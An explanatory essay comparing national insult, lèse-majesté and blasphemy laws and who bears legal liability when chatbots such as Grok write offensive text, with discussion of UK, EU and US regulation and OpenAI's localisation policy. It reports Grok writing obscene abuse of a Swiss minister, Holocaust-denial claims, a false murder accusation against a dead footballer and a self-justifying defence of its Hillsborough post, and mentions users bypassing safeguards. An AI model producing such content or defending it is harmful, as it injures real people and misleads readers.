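German politicians must tolerate more abuse than other people, but insults that go too far carry higher penalties. Section 188 of the Criminal Code raises the maximum sentence for publicly insulting someone active in political life, from local councillors upwards, to three years in prison. The insult must relate to the target's public position and be likely to make their public work substantially harder. The section did not cover plain insult until 2021, when parliament extended it in a law against right-wing extremism and hate crime, as the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages explain in *Der Straftatbestand der gegen Personen des politischen Lebens gerichteten Beleidigung*. Prosecutors who see a special public interest can bring a case without a complaint from the politician, but the politician can veto it.

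Section 188 doesn't make any lawful remark criminal, because the words must already be an insult under section 185. The constitutional protection of free speech limits what counts as an insult. In *1 BvR 986/25* (2025), a case about remarks to a head teacher over Covid rules, the Federal Constitutional Court required judges to read words in context, as an unprejudiced average audience would. Judges must then normally weigh free speech against the target's honour. Kubiciel (2026), in *§ 188 StGB*, lists the exceptions to this weighing: abuse with no discernible connection to any issue, words that are insulting in their very form, and attacks on human dignity. On this account, people may insult politicians without penalty as long as the remark has some connection to an issue.

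A roast often lacks one. The closest German case is *1 BvR 2721/24* (2025), about a YouTuber with almost 600,000 subscribers who considered his videos satire. Two of them cut from footage of a politician to a film clip of someone shouting an obscene name for a woman. In a third, about migration, he called another politician a "bloated steamed dumpling". The trial court convicted him of three insults under section 185. The regional court upheld the convictions. It accepted that politicians must tolerate sharper criticism than private citizens, but found that these remarks merely degraded the women. It also counted against him that he had deliberately edited the abuse into the videos, rather than blurting it out in an argument.

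The YouTuber replied that the dumpling's steam stood for hot air, which would make the phrase a comment on failed policy. The Constitutional Court did not rule on that argument, rejecting his complaint as inadmissible because he had not engaged properly with its case law on art and satire. The convictions stand, but they are weaker authority than a ruling on the merits would be. Even so, a roast is always deliberate, and one that dwells on the minister's body would be risky in Germany, while jokes about the minister's budget would be much safer.

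German police recorded 4,792 offences under section 188 in 2025, up from 2,598 in 2023, according to osna.fm's *Police Data Shows Rising Cases Against Public Figures*. These figures include defamation of politicians as well as insult, and most cases don't lead to a conviction. Kubiciel reports 54 convictions and 430 investigations in Bavaria in 2023, and 36 convictions and 234 investigations in Baden-Württemberg. An investigation can be unpleasant even without a conviction, since police have searched a home over a meme that called a minister a moron.

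Critics of section 188, such as the legal scholar Elisa Hoven, argue that it punishes speech more harshly exactly where speech should check state power. Kubiciel, a criminal law professor, defends it, arguing that dozens of mayors and other local officials have left office or not stood again in recent years, and that local officials can't protect themselves as easily as national politicians. He blames the worst cases on police and prosecutors who overlook the constitutional limits.

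Both arguments seem right about different people, and Germany's state justice ministers reached much the same view in June 2026. The Justizministerkonferenz's *Reform des strafrechtlichen Ehrschutzes für Personen des politischen Lebens* (2026) proposed keeping the heavier penalty for insults to local politicians and treating insults to anyone else as the ordinary offence, a change only the federal parliament can make. The resolution came after a court fined a Facebook user for calling Chancellor Friedrich Merz "Lügenfritz" (roughly "Lying Fritz"), according to ntv's *Justizminister wollen Paragrafen zu Politikerbeleidigungen eindampfen* (2026).

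### Monarchs and presidents

Lèse-majesté is the offence of insulting a monarch, which some countries extend to presidents. Section 112 of Thailand's Criminal Code punishes anyone who "defames, insults or threatens" the king, the queen, the heir or the regent with three to 15 years in prison. Courts can impose a separate sentence for each post or speech. The longest combined sentence is 50 years, according to *The unsayable* (2026) by the human rights federation FIDH. FIDH counts at least 461 people prosecuted between May 2014 and July 2026, of whom at least 199 received prison sentences. Since 2024 courts have refused about 90% of bail applications, so many defendants are jailed long before a verdict.

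Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy can punish words that are not rude, and acts that involve no words. Tiwagorn Withiton is serving six years for posting a photograph of himself in a T-shirt that read "I have lost faith in the monarchy". *Tiwagorn targeted for more 112* (2026), a post on Political Prisoners in Thailand, a blog that campaigns against the law, reports that the Supreme Court upheld his conviction in May 2026. The same blog's *112 shame* (2026) reports that a court sentenced an intellectually disabled man to three years in August 2026 in a case over a TikTok video of him sitting on the king's portrait. A satirical verse about the king would be a much clearer offence than either.

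In Thailand, anyone may report a suspected insult to the police, and some royalists do so habitually. Political Prisoners in Thailand's *Political persecution* (2026) reports that Thai Lawyers for Human Rights, which represents many defendants, counted 321 cases between July 2020 and June 2026, at least 171 of which began with a complaint from a member of the public. So a writer can end up in court over a verse even if the government has no interest in it.

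The law can also apply to people who only pass on someone else's words. In 2011 a Thai court sentenced Joe Gordon, a Thai-born American, to two and a half years in prison for posting translated excerpts from a banned biography of the king. Gordon had posted them while living in Colorado, and the police arrested him when he visited Thailand. He received a royal pardon the following year.

Turkey protects its president in a similar way, with lower penalties but many more cases. Article 299 of the Turkish Penal Code punishes insulting the president with one to four years in prison, and more if the insult is public. The Justice Ministry recorded about 160,000 investigations and nearly 13,000 convictions between 2014, when Recep Tayyip Erdoğan became president, and 2020. One defendant, Vedat Şorli, received a suspended sentence of more than 11 months for Facebook posts that included a caricature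 of Erdoğan in a dress. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this violated Şorli's freedom of expression. It held that a head of state should not have special protection from criticism, and called on Turkey to amend the article.

A separate Turkish law of 1951 protects Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic, who died in 1938. Publicly insulting his memory carries one to three years in prison, and damaging a statue of him carries up to five. Atatürk is in effect a national symbol, and other countries protect symbols too. Germany punishes disparagement of its flag or anthem with up to three years in prison, whereas the US Supreme Court held in Texas v. Johnson (1989) that burning the American flag in protest is protected speech.

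Satire about foreign rulers used to be riskier in Germany. In 2016 the comedian Jan Böhmermann read a deliberately obscene poem about Erdoğan on German television, and Turkey demanded a prosecution under section 103, which protected foreign heads of state. Prosecutors dropped the case, and parliament abolished the section with effect from 2018. Brandner and Renner (2025), members of parliament for the far-right AfD, recount this in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Meinungsfreiheit*, a bill to abolish section 188 as well. But a Hamburg civil court banned Böhmermann from repeating most of the poem. Mild satire about the king of Thailand is therefore safe in Germany, but obscene verse might still count as an ordinary insult.

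Publicly insulting a foreign head of state is still a crime in Switzerland, punishable by up to three years in prison. Prosecution requires a request from the foreign government and permission from the Swiss government. Japan abolished lèse-majesté in 1947, but its penal code lets a foreign country's representative file an insult complaint on behalf of that country's monarch or president.

### Religion

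Blasphemy laws protect a religion, or its followers' feelings, from insult. Pakistan's harshest is section 295-C of the Penal Code, which covers derogatory remarks about the Prophet Muhammad, whether direct or by insinuation. The text doesn't require intent to insult. It allows death or life imprisonment, but judges have treated death as mandatory since a 1990 ruling by the Federal Shariat Court. Pakistan is not known to have executed anyone for the offence, but mobs have killed dozens of people after accusations. Asia Bibi, a Christian farm worker, spent about eight years on death row before the Supreme Court acquitted her in 2018 for lack of reliable evidence. In July 2024 the National Commission for Human Rights counted 767 people in jail over blasphemy accusations, many of them over online material, up from 213 in 2023. Newspapers generally leave out the words at issue, because repeating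 them could bring a new accusation.

India's law covers every religion but requires much more proof. Section 299 of its new criminal code (section 295A of the old one) punishes insults to a religion or its beliefs with up to three years in prison if the speaker acts with "deliberate and malicious intention" to outrage believers' feelings. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1957 because it leaves out careless or unintended insults. The intent requirement protects defendants at trial, but not necessarily from arrest. In January 2021 police in Indore arrested the comedian Munawar Faruqui over jokes about Hindu gods that witnesses said he hadn't told at that show. He spent more than a month in jail before the Supreme Court granted him bail.

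Many Western countries have abolished blasphemy offences, including England and Wales in 2008, Norway and Iceland in 2015, Canada in 2018 and New Zealand in 2019. Ireland removed its offence after a referendum in 2018. Others have kept narrower rules. Germany still imposes up to three years in prison for insulting a religion in a way that could disturb the public peace. Austria fined a woman €480 for suggesting at seminars that Muhammad had paedophilic tendencies, and the European Court of Human Rights upheld the conviction in 2018.

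Denmark abolished its blasphemy offence in 2017 but partly reversed course in 2023, after a series of Quran burnings caused a diplomatic crisis and raised fears of terrorism. Its parliament banned the "improper treatment" of religious texts in public or in material meant for wide distribution. Since December 2023, burning, tearing or soiling a holy book has carried up to two years in prison. The ban covers only what people do to the text, so they may still publish a harshly critical essay about the Quran or draw a cartoon of Muhammad. The law therefore has almost no bearing on what a person or a chatbot writes.

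### The roast and the verse in seven countries

The table assumes that a person wrote the text and posted it publicly in the country listed, although text by the chatbot Grok has already led to cases in Switzerland and Turkey. The roast is vulgar, mocks the looks of a minister from the country listed, and contains no believable factual claims. The verse mocks the public conduct of the king of Thailand without obscenity or factual claims.

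| Country | Roast of a minister | Verse about the king of Thailand |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Lawful | Lawful |
| India | **Uncertain.** No special offence protects ministers, but police may use other laws | Probably lawful |
| Japan | **Uncertain.** May be an insult if the minister complains | Probably lawful |
| Switzerland | **Uncertain.** May be an insult if the minister complains, with a monetary penalty at most | **Uncertain.** A prosecution would need a Thai request and Swiss government permission |
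| Germany | Probably a crime if it is mere abuse | Lawful |
| Turkey | Probably a crime, with a higher penalty if it concerns the minister's duties | Probably lawful |
| Thailand | **Uncertain.** Ordinary insult carries at most a month in prison, but defamation carries more | Crime, with three to 15 years in prison |

Thai politicians use defamation law. Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul filed a complaint against a man accused of posting a fake bank slip showing a payment to Anutin, according to Political Prisoners in Thailand's *7 million baht 112* (2026). In November 2026 police also charged the man under section 112 over a Facebook comment about the king.

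### Why countries can't be ranked by strictness

A provider cannot rank all countries from lenient to strict, because in many pairs each country is stricter than the other on some subject. India and Thailand are one such pair. In India, abusing a Dalit by caste name in public view can lead to five years in prison, while mocking the prime minister is not an offence in itself. Thailand has no general hate speech offence, but a T-shirt about the monarchy can lead to six years in prison.

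France and Pakistan differ in much the same way. France punishes racist insults and Holocaust denial, but in 2013 it abolished the offence of insulting its president. In 2007 a Paris court acquitted the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* over cartoons of Muhammad. Publishing such cartoons in Pakistan could lead to a death sentence, but no law there specifically bans Holocaust denial.

Countries with heavier penalties don't always enforce them more often. Thailand's maximum sentence for insulting the king is nearly four times Turkey's basic maximum for insulting the president, yet Turkish courts have convicted far more people.

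The United States is at or near the lenient end on all these subjects, but no single country is the strictest on all of them. A provider that followed the strictest rule on every subject would have to combine Thai law on the monarchy, Pakistani law on prophets and German law on the Holocaust, and the result would be stricter than the law of any country it serves.

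## Who is legally responsible for offensive words a model writes

The national laws compared so far assume a human author. When a chatbot writes the roast of a minister, one user has the idea, the model composes the words, and a second user or a social network may make them public. Criminal law normally requires a person, or a company acting through people, to do a prohibited act with a prohibited state of mind. Because it doesn't treat a model as a person, prosecutors must look for the act and the state of mind in the user who prompted the model, the user who posted the reply, the platform that displayed it, or the model's provider.

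Most of the test cases concern Grok, a chatbot that xAI built into the social network X. Both companies are now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Users can talk to Grok privately or tag its account in a post on X to get a public reply.

### Private chats

If a user in Bern privately asks a chatbot for a vulgar roast of a minister and doesn't share it, probably nobody has committed an offence, because the only human reader is the person who asked. Insult generally requires someone to communicate the abuse to another person, and most hate speech offences require publication or distribution.

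Broadly worded laws leave some doubt. The Chabloz case established that a message can count as sent under Britain's section 127 even if nobody receives it. On a literal reading, a user who types an abusive prompt has sent a message, and the company whose server returns the reply may have sent one too. But a translator or a curious user would rarely have the intent or awareness that the offence requires, and a prosecution over a chat that nobody else saw is hard to imagine.

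### The user who posts and the user who prompts

A user who copies the roast from a private chat and posts it is the easiest person to hold responsible, because they have read the words and chosen to publish them. It makes little difference who composed them. English racial hatred law can already make people liable for publishing someone else's words, and Joe Gordon was held liable for doing so in Thailand. A label such as "Grok wrote this" doesn't remove the user's liability, although quoting the words to criticise them might.

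When a user tags Grok in public, the request causes the reply to be published, and the user sees the exact words only when everyone else does. Not having seen them in advance is a weak defence for someone who asked for vulgar abuse of a named person and got it. Criminal law has long treated a person who commits an offence through a machine, or through someone who doesn't understand what is happening, as the offender.

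A user has a much better defence if the model's reply goes beyond the request. Someone who asks for a gentle joke and gets a slur, or asks a neutral question about history and gets Holocaust denial, didn't intend the offensive content. In such cases the text may be unlawful even though the user isn't guilty, which leaves the platform and the provider as the parties who could be responsible.

### The platform and the provider

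The law often shields a platform from liability for what its users write until the platform knows about it. In the EU, for example, a hosting service isn't liable for a user's illegal content if it doesn't know about the content or removes it quickly after finding out. This protection is for content that comes from users, so a platform has a weaker claim to it when it displays replies from its own chatbot.

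In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction against xAI because Grok's account on X had falsely stated that taxpayers fund the German campaign group Campact. The court treated the statement as xAI's own. The case concerned a false claim of fact rather than an insult, and this kind of injunction doesn't require proof of intent. Even so, the ruling suggests that a German court could order a provider to stop its chatbot from repeating an unlawful insult.

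Criminal liability is harder to prove because of the mental element. A provider knows that some users will ask for racist jokes and that its model will sometimes write them, but nobody at the company reads a particular joke before the user does. Prosecutors would therefore find it almost impossible to prove that a provider intended to stir up hatred, unless its managers wanted that result. The English racial hatred offence doesn't always require that intention, but it gives a defence to publishers who didn't intend to stir up hatred, didn't know what the material contained and had no reason to suspect it.

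Prosecutors can instead allege complicity, which generally means knowingly helping someone else commit an offence. Knowing that some customers may misuse a product is usually not enough, which is why a spray paint maker is not an accomplice to racist graffiti. The case is stronger if the company left the model unchanged after repeated complaints about the same kind of output, or advertised that the model would produce it.

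Defenders of providers argue that the user alone is responsible. The libertarian magazine Reason, in *Users Made Grok Post Offensive Soccer Jokes*, calls Grok "merely a tool" that can't produce anything without a prompt, and argues that it makes no sense to hold X or Musk responsible for what users prompt it to write. xAI has taken a similar position in court. Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company sued a user accused of bypassing Grok's safeguards to generate illegal images. Developpez's *xAI d'Elon Musk, ne pouvant plus nier que Grok génère du contenu* interprets the suit as an attempt to present xAI as the neutral supplier of a tool, so that liability in future cases falls on the user.

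The argument that a model is only a tool, like a pen, is strong when a user works hard to defeat a refusal. It is weaker when a one-line request is enough, because the model, unlike a pen, supplies the insults, and the provider could have trained it to decline. But failing to prevent an insult makes a provider guilty only if the offence punishes carelessness, and most of the insult and hatred offences discussed here do not.

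### Four cases about Grok

Turkey acted first, when on 9 July 2025 a criminal court in Ankara blocked access to some of Grok's posts for insulting President Erdoğan, Atatürk and religious values. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* reports that the authorities had identified about 50 posts and also opened an investigation. Grok remained available in Turkey, and xAI said it was removing inappropriate posts and had acted to ban hate speech. A blocking order targets content, so the court didn't need to decide whether anyone at xAI, or any user, had committed the crime of insulting the president. Even so, the order is the clearest example of a state using insult law against a chatbot's words.

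In November 2025, Grok stated in a French-language post that the Auschwitz gas chambers had used Zyklon B to prevent typhus, not to murder people, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. It later called the reply wrong and cited evidence that the gas had killed more than a million people there. Adamson reported in *France moves against Musk's Grok chatbot after Holocaust denial claims* that several ministers had referred Grok's posts to the Paris prosecutor as "manifestly illicit", and that two rights groups had filed a criminal complaint against Grok and X. The prosecutor added the posts to an investigation of X that had begun in January 2025 over suspected manipulation of the network's algorithm.

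Investigators searched X's Paris offices in February 2026. X denied wrongdoing and called the search "politicised", according to Borowski in *Will Elon Musk appear before the French courts?* Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, did not attend interviews in April. In May the prosecutor opened a full judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. The prosecutor asked the judges to place X Corp, xAI, its holding company, Musk and Yaccarino under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). If Musk, Yaccarino or the companies ignored a summons, the judges could issue a warrant that would have the same effect as placing them under formal investigation.

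The suspected offences include complicity in denying crimes against humanity, according to Arab News' *French prosecutors seek charges against Elon Musk and X* (2026). Most of the others, such as complicity in distributing sexual images of children, have nothing to do with offensive words. So even a conviction might not settle whether a provider can be guilty of what its model wrote about Auschwitz. At the end of August 2026, Johanna Brousse, head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, which is a step short of trial. She did so in a book described in Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026).

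On 10 March 2026, a Swiss pensioner on X asked Grok for a vulgar roast of Switzerland's finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter. Grok's reply was full of obscenities about her and her work, and ended with an offer to write a harsher version or roast someone else. The user deleted the exchange within two days and later called it a "harmless technical exercise", according to Hirt and Luthi in *Swiss finance minister sues for defamation over Grok-created post*. Keller-Sutter filed a criminal complaint for defamation and insult against persons unknown.

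A spokesperson for Keller-Sutter's ministry asked prosecutors to look beyond the pensioner and examine whether those responsible at X had made Grok available knowing or intending that people could use it to commit offences, or had breached a duty of care. Hirt and Luthi note that under Swiss law a person responsible for a publication who intentionally fails to prevent the release of offensive material can face up to three years in prison. But Swiss law normally punishes only the author of an unlawful publication, or the responsible editor if the author can't be identified or tried in Switzerland. X may therefore avoid liability if the pensioner counts as the author, and it isn't obvious how the rule would apply if the software does.

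Grok's unprompted offer to write something more extreme counts against the argument that it is only a tool. The offer doesn't prove that anyone at X intended a crime, since chatbots routinely end replies by suggesting a next step. Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister files digital abuse complaint against AI chatbot Grok* (2026) reported in April that prosecutors would have to decide whether to pursue the pensioner or others, and what responsibility X bears. The Bern public prosecutor's office has since opened an investigation for insult and defamation, according to Swissinfo's *Criminal investigation launched after Swiss minister’s chatbot misogyny complaint*.

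In Britain, also in March 2026, X users asked Grok for "vulgar" posts about football clubs. One reply falsely blamed Liverpool supporters for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, a crowd crush in which 97 people died. Others mocked the dead of the 1971 Ibrox and 1958 Munich disasters. When a user asked for a roast of Diogo Jota, a Liverpool player who had died in a car crash with his brother, Grok accused Jota of murdering his brother. Elliott's *Elon Musk’s Grok blasted for 'sickening' racist rants in 'vulgar' X trend* reports that similar requests produced racist abuse about Islam and Hinduism. The government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible", and X deleted many of them.

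When users objected to the Hillsborough post, Grok wrote that it "doesn't qualify as hate speech under UK law" because football fans aren't a protected group. That is correct for the offences of stirring up hatred, but other laws apply too. The section 127 offence of sending a grossly offensive message doesn't require a protected group, and Elliott notes that prosecutors have pursued fans for chants mocking the same disaster. Grok replied that the context was different because its post was an exaggerated reply to a request for banter. Context matters under section 127, but a court would decide how much, and it could well find mockery of the Hillsborough dead grossly offensive. The prosecution would still have to identify a person who sent the message with the necessary intent or awareness, and the user who asked Grok not to "hold back" is a likelier candidate than anyone at xAI.

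### Platform duties in the United Kingdom

The British government's response relied on regulation rather than criminal law. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, a social network must assess the risk that people in the UK will encounter illegal content on it, take appropriate steps to reduce that risk, and remove such content quickly once aware of it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company that fails to do this up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom doesn't have to prove that the company intended anyone to see a racist post, and it doesn't order the removal of particular posts. Ofcom says platforms must decide for themselves whether content breaks UK law, according to the technology news site DIGIT.

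Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the UK's Online Safety Act doesn't cover a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases to answer, and it can't generate pornography. But if a user shares a chatbot's words on a social network, such as by posting a roast on X, the network has the same duties as for words that a person wrote.

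This gap mattered when Ofcom responded to sexualised images that users had made with Grok. In January 2026 it opened a case against X over the images and considered opening another against xAI. Ofcom (2026) announced in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, although it was still examining xAI's age checks for pornography. The law firm CMS, in *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* (2026), says the reason is that xAI's service has no user-to-user or search element. Ofcom's explanation was a little narrower, because it concerned images made without an internet search. The Act could cover a written answer that draws on search results, even though it does not cover a verse that the model composes unaided.

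It is also unclear whether the Act's duties to remove content from social networks cover Grok's public replies on X. Those duties apply to content that users generate, including with an automated tool that a user "applies". A person who tags Grok and asks for abuse arguably applies such a tool. But Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026) points out that posts from an account the provider controls are not user-generated, whether a person or a chatbot writes them. On that view, X might have no duty under these provisions to remove a racist reply from Grok's own account, though it would have to act if a user reposted the same words. The government says that the Act covers chatbots that let users share content, and that these chatbots must prevent illegal content.

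The law firm Winston Taylor identifies another gap. A platform has to act only on content that amounts to an offence, and most offences require a particular state of mind. A bot's output can amount to an offence under the Act, but the firm asks whether a bot can have that state of mind, or whether the law can attribute the user's or the provider's to it. It suggests that intent is easier to infer from a bot that follows fixed rules than from an AI model whose replies are less predictable.

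In March 2026 the House of Lords voted to make it an offence to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). One peer complained in the debate that police don't recognise a chatbot as a person and so have no perpetrator to pursue (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act, and in April MPs rejected the idea of criminalising developers, according to Figueiredo's *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal* (2026).

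Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, lets ministers close the gap by making regulations that impose the Online Safety Act's illegal content duties on any internet service that can generate AI content. The regulations could cover illegal output that no user shares and providers based abroad. Ministers had to report on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they had already put draft regulations before Parliament. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) concludes that the Act "only lays the groundwork" for regulating chatbots, and Winston Taylor's *Online Safety Regime Extended By Children's Wellbeing And Schools Act* (2026) considers new duties unlikely before 2027.

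The Act does change criminal law in two relevant ways. From 29 June 2026, a company also commits any offence that one of its senior managers commits while acting within their actual or apparent authority, with an exception for some conduct entirely outside the UK. Prosecutors can use this only if they first prove a manager guilty, which seems unlikely for Grok's football posts. The Act also criminalises making or supplying programs designed to generate sexual images of children or fake intimate images of real people. Parliament passed no comparable offence for models that write slurs.

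### When EU law reaches a chatbot

The EU's Digital Services Act also regulates services rather than speakers. It defines illegal content as anything that breaks EU law or the law of a member state, and it does not define hate speech. A racist joke can therefore be illegal content in France and lawful in another member state. The Act applies to chatbots in two main ways.

One way to assign legal responsibility is through the large platform that contains the chatbot. X already has to assess and reduce the risks its service creates. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings over Grok because it suspected that X had not properly assessed the risks of introducing the chatbot. The proceedings followed the scandal over sexualised images, but the same duty covers the spread of illegal hate speech.

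The other route is for the chatbot itself to count as a search engine. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", its first such designation of a chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The category starts at 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million for ChatGPT (PPC Land, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). It had until the end of December to comply with the extra duties.

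It was unclear whether ChatGPT counted as a search engine, because it composes answers and search engines traditionally return links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued in February for a functional reading that would include services that synthesise answers, and the Commission later reached the same result. These rules still mostly don't apply to smaller chatbots, or to chatbots that have no search function and aren't part of a platform.

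Designation requires OpenAI to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which arise from the design or use of the service as a whole, and the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for failing to do so. Designation doesn't make the company guilty of an offence whenever ChatGPT writes an unlawful insult. The listed risks include both the spread of illegal content and harm to freedom of expression, so a provider can't safely comply with the Act by refusing every request that contains an offensive word.

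### Immunity and free speech in the United States

In the United States, offensive speech alone rarely makes anyone liable, because a person may lawfully publish the slur joke, the vulgar roast and the Holocaust-denial text. A provider's liability mostly comes into question when offensive output is also defamatory, threatening or part of other unlawful conduct, for example if the roast includes a believable but invented claim that the minister takes bribes.

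If a user wrote that claim, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act would protect the platform. The 1996 law bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. It defines a provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A company whose model wrote the sentence about bribes seems to fit that definition, and if so, it would have no immunity.

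Courts have allowed section 230 to protect services that offer neutral tools for users' own content, and a provider can counter that its model is such a tool because it only rearranges what the user and the training data supplied. This argument is plausible when the user dictates a claim and the model corrects the spelling, but much less plausible when the model invents the claim. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written text goes beyond what section 230 protects. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have also said that it doesn't cover generative AI. These remarks don't bind courts, and the Supreme Court has not decided the question.

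A provider without immunity can still win in court. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and soon realised the claim was false, and partly because Walters couldn't show that OpenAI was at fault. OpenAI knew that its model made mistakes, but that didn't mean it knew this statement was false. Prosecutors elsewhere face the same difficulty in proving a provider's state of mind.

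Courts have also not settled whether the First Amendment protects a model's output as speech. The mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide sued Character Technologies, whose chatbots he had used heavily. The company argued that the chatbots' words were protected speech, which its users had a right to receive. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

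The best argument that the First Amendment protects a model's output is that engineers make choices about what the model will write, much as an editor does, and that readers have their own right to receive ideas. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of other people's posts as expression. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, suggested in a separate opinion that this protection might weaken if a company leaves the decisions to an AI. No human chooses the particular words of a chatbot's joke or means anything by them. If courts find that the output isn't speech, a state could forbid models to write slurs that its residents may legally write themselves, but such a ban would almost certainly fail if courts find that it is speech.

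In the United States, a company that claims First Amendment protection for a model's answers as its own editorial choices makes it harder to argue under section 230 that someone else supplied the words.

Some state governments are using claims that may avoid both questions. In November 2026 Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX and affiliated companies over sexualised images made with Grok. *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports that Oregon's suit relies on consumer protection law, alleging that the companies misrepresented Grok's safety features and failed to disclose known risks. SpaceX blames users who deliberately broke its terms and worked to get round its safeguards. A state could bring a similar claim against a provider that promised its chatbot wouldn't write slurs and then let it write them, even if the slurs were lawful.

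### Established and alleged pressures

Providers already face court orders and regulatory duties, but they have so far only been accused of committing speech crimes through their models. The table lists the orders and duties separately from the accusations.

| Legal pressure | Status |
|---|---|
| Court orders to block a chatbot's posts | **Established** in Turkey, for about 50 posts |
| Civil injunctions against a provider over its model's output | **Established.** The Hamburg order concerned a false statement; a Dutch court's order in March 2026 concerned sexualised images |
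| UK duties on social networks | **Established** for AI text that users share; uncertain for replies from a provider's own account |
| UK duties on chatbots with no sharing, search or pornography | **Not established.** Ministers have the power to create them |
| EU duty to reduce systemic risks | **Established** for X and, after a transition ending in December 2026, for ChatGPT |
| Complicity of X, xAI and their managers in Holocaust denial | **Alleged** in the French judicial investigation |
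| Criminal responsibility of people at X for a prompted roast | **Alleged** in the Swiss complaint |
| US liability for defamatory output | **Unsettled,** and of little relevance to abuse that makes no factual claim |

A provider whose chatbot only answers privately faces much less legal risk than one whose chatbot publishes replies on a social network. All four Grok cases began with public posts. With a private chatbot, the user who publishes an offensive joke bears most of the criminal risk, and the provider's main legal concern is regulation of the whole service.

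## The case for adapting refusals to each country

The better reasons for adapting refusals to each country mostly concern who should set the limits of speech and who should bear the burden of another country's law. Fear of prosecution is a weak reason because a private chatbot exposes its provider to little criminal risk.

### Arguments for localisation

In a democracy, elected legislatures make speech law and revise it as opinion changes. Denmark's parliament, for example, abolished the country's blasphemy offence and later banned Quran burning. Danes who disagree with either decision can vote for different members, but they have no say in who runs a company in San Francisco. A provider that wrote Holocaust denial for users in Germany because American law allows it would be overruling the German parliament on a question that Germans have particular reason to decide for themselves.

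OpenAI has expressed a similar reluctance to act as a judge. It wants its models to follow a ranked set of instructions rather than weigh each one by its benefit to society, because otherwise, it says, it "would be in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI was writing about instructions from users and developers, but the same reluctance is a reason to let parliaments set the limits of satire.

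The argument that providers should defer to a country's voters is only as strong as those voters' control over the law. In 2024, Thailand's Constitutional Court dissolved the party that had won the most seats in the previous year's election because it had campaigned to amend the law against insulting the monarchy. A provider that enforces that law in Thailand can't simply claim to be deferring to Thai voters.

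Localisation also protects people outside the country that made the law. The student in Toronto who wants a verse about the Thai king can't vote in Thailand and isn't breaking Canadian law. Under localisation, the Thai rule wouldn't cause the model to refuse that student's request. This is the most persuasive argument for localisation over the strictest-law default, and it holds whether or not the Thai rule is a good one.

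Supporters add that the same words can do more harm in one place than in another. People in Halle recognize "Everything for Germany" as a Nazi slogan, while to most people elsewhere it sounds like a football chant. An Indian caste name can humiliate a Dalit in Kerala and mean nothing to a reader in Oslo. A company that wrote one list of offensive expressions at its headquarters would miss many of these and might ban others where they are harmless. However, this is an argument for understanding context, and the user's country is only part of that. A caste insult posted in London can hurt Dalits who live there just as much.

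The practical argument is that governments can block a service that ignores their laws. Thailand blocked YouTube for several months in 2007 over videos mocking its king, and lifted the block after Google, YouTube's owner, agreed to hide such videos from users in Thailand. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after the data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. When a chatbot is blocked, people lose its help with homework, translation and medical questions as well as its satire. Compliance doesn't always prevent a block, though. Turkey blocked YouTube for more than two years from 2008 over videos insulting Atatürk. Google had already hidden some of them from users in Turkey, but a prosecutor wanted them removed worldwide.

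Localisation may also protect the user. Someone in Bangkok who posts a chatbot's verse about the king risks years in prison, while the provider's staff in California risk very little. Providing the verse without mentioning the user's risk seems careless. But a warning would give the user the same information as a refusal and leave the decision to them, so this is a better argument for localised warnings than for localised refusals.

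### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI set out the most detailed public policy of this kind in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, published on 6 February 2026. It argues that few countries can develop the most capable models themselves, so most need a way to adapt an existing one. OpenAI says adaptation includes speaking local languages with local accents, respecting local laws, and reflecting cultural norms and values. Through its OpenAI for Countries programme, the company offers governments localised systems that still run on its global model.

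OpenAI sets some limits on every deployment, including those for governments. It says it won't allow its models to enable severe harms such as violence, persecution or mass surveillance. It also prohibits using them for targeted exclusion or manipulation, or to undermine participation in civic processes, and it commits to protecting users' privacy.

OpenAI makes further promises for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Users should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. Localisation may affect language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". As under the 2025 rules, each response must tell the user what ChatGPT has omitted for legal reasons and why, but it identifies only the type of information. ChatGPT must also point out anything added.

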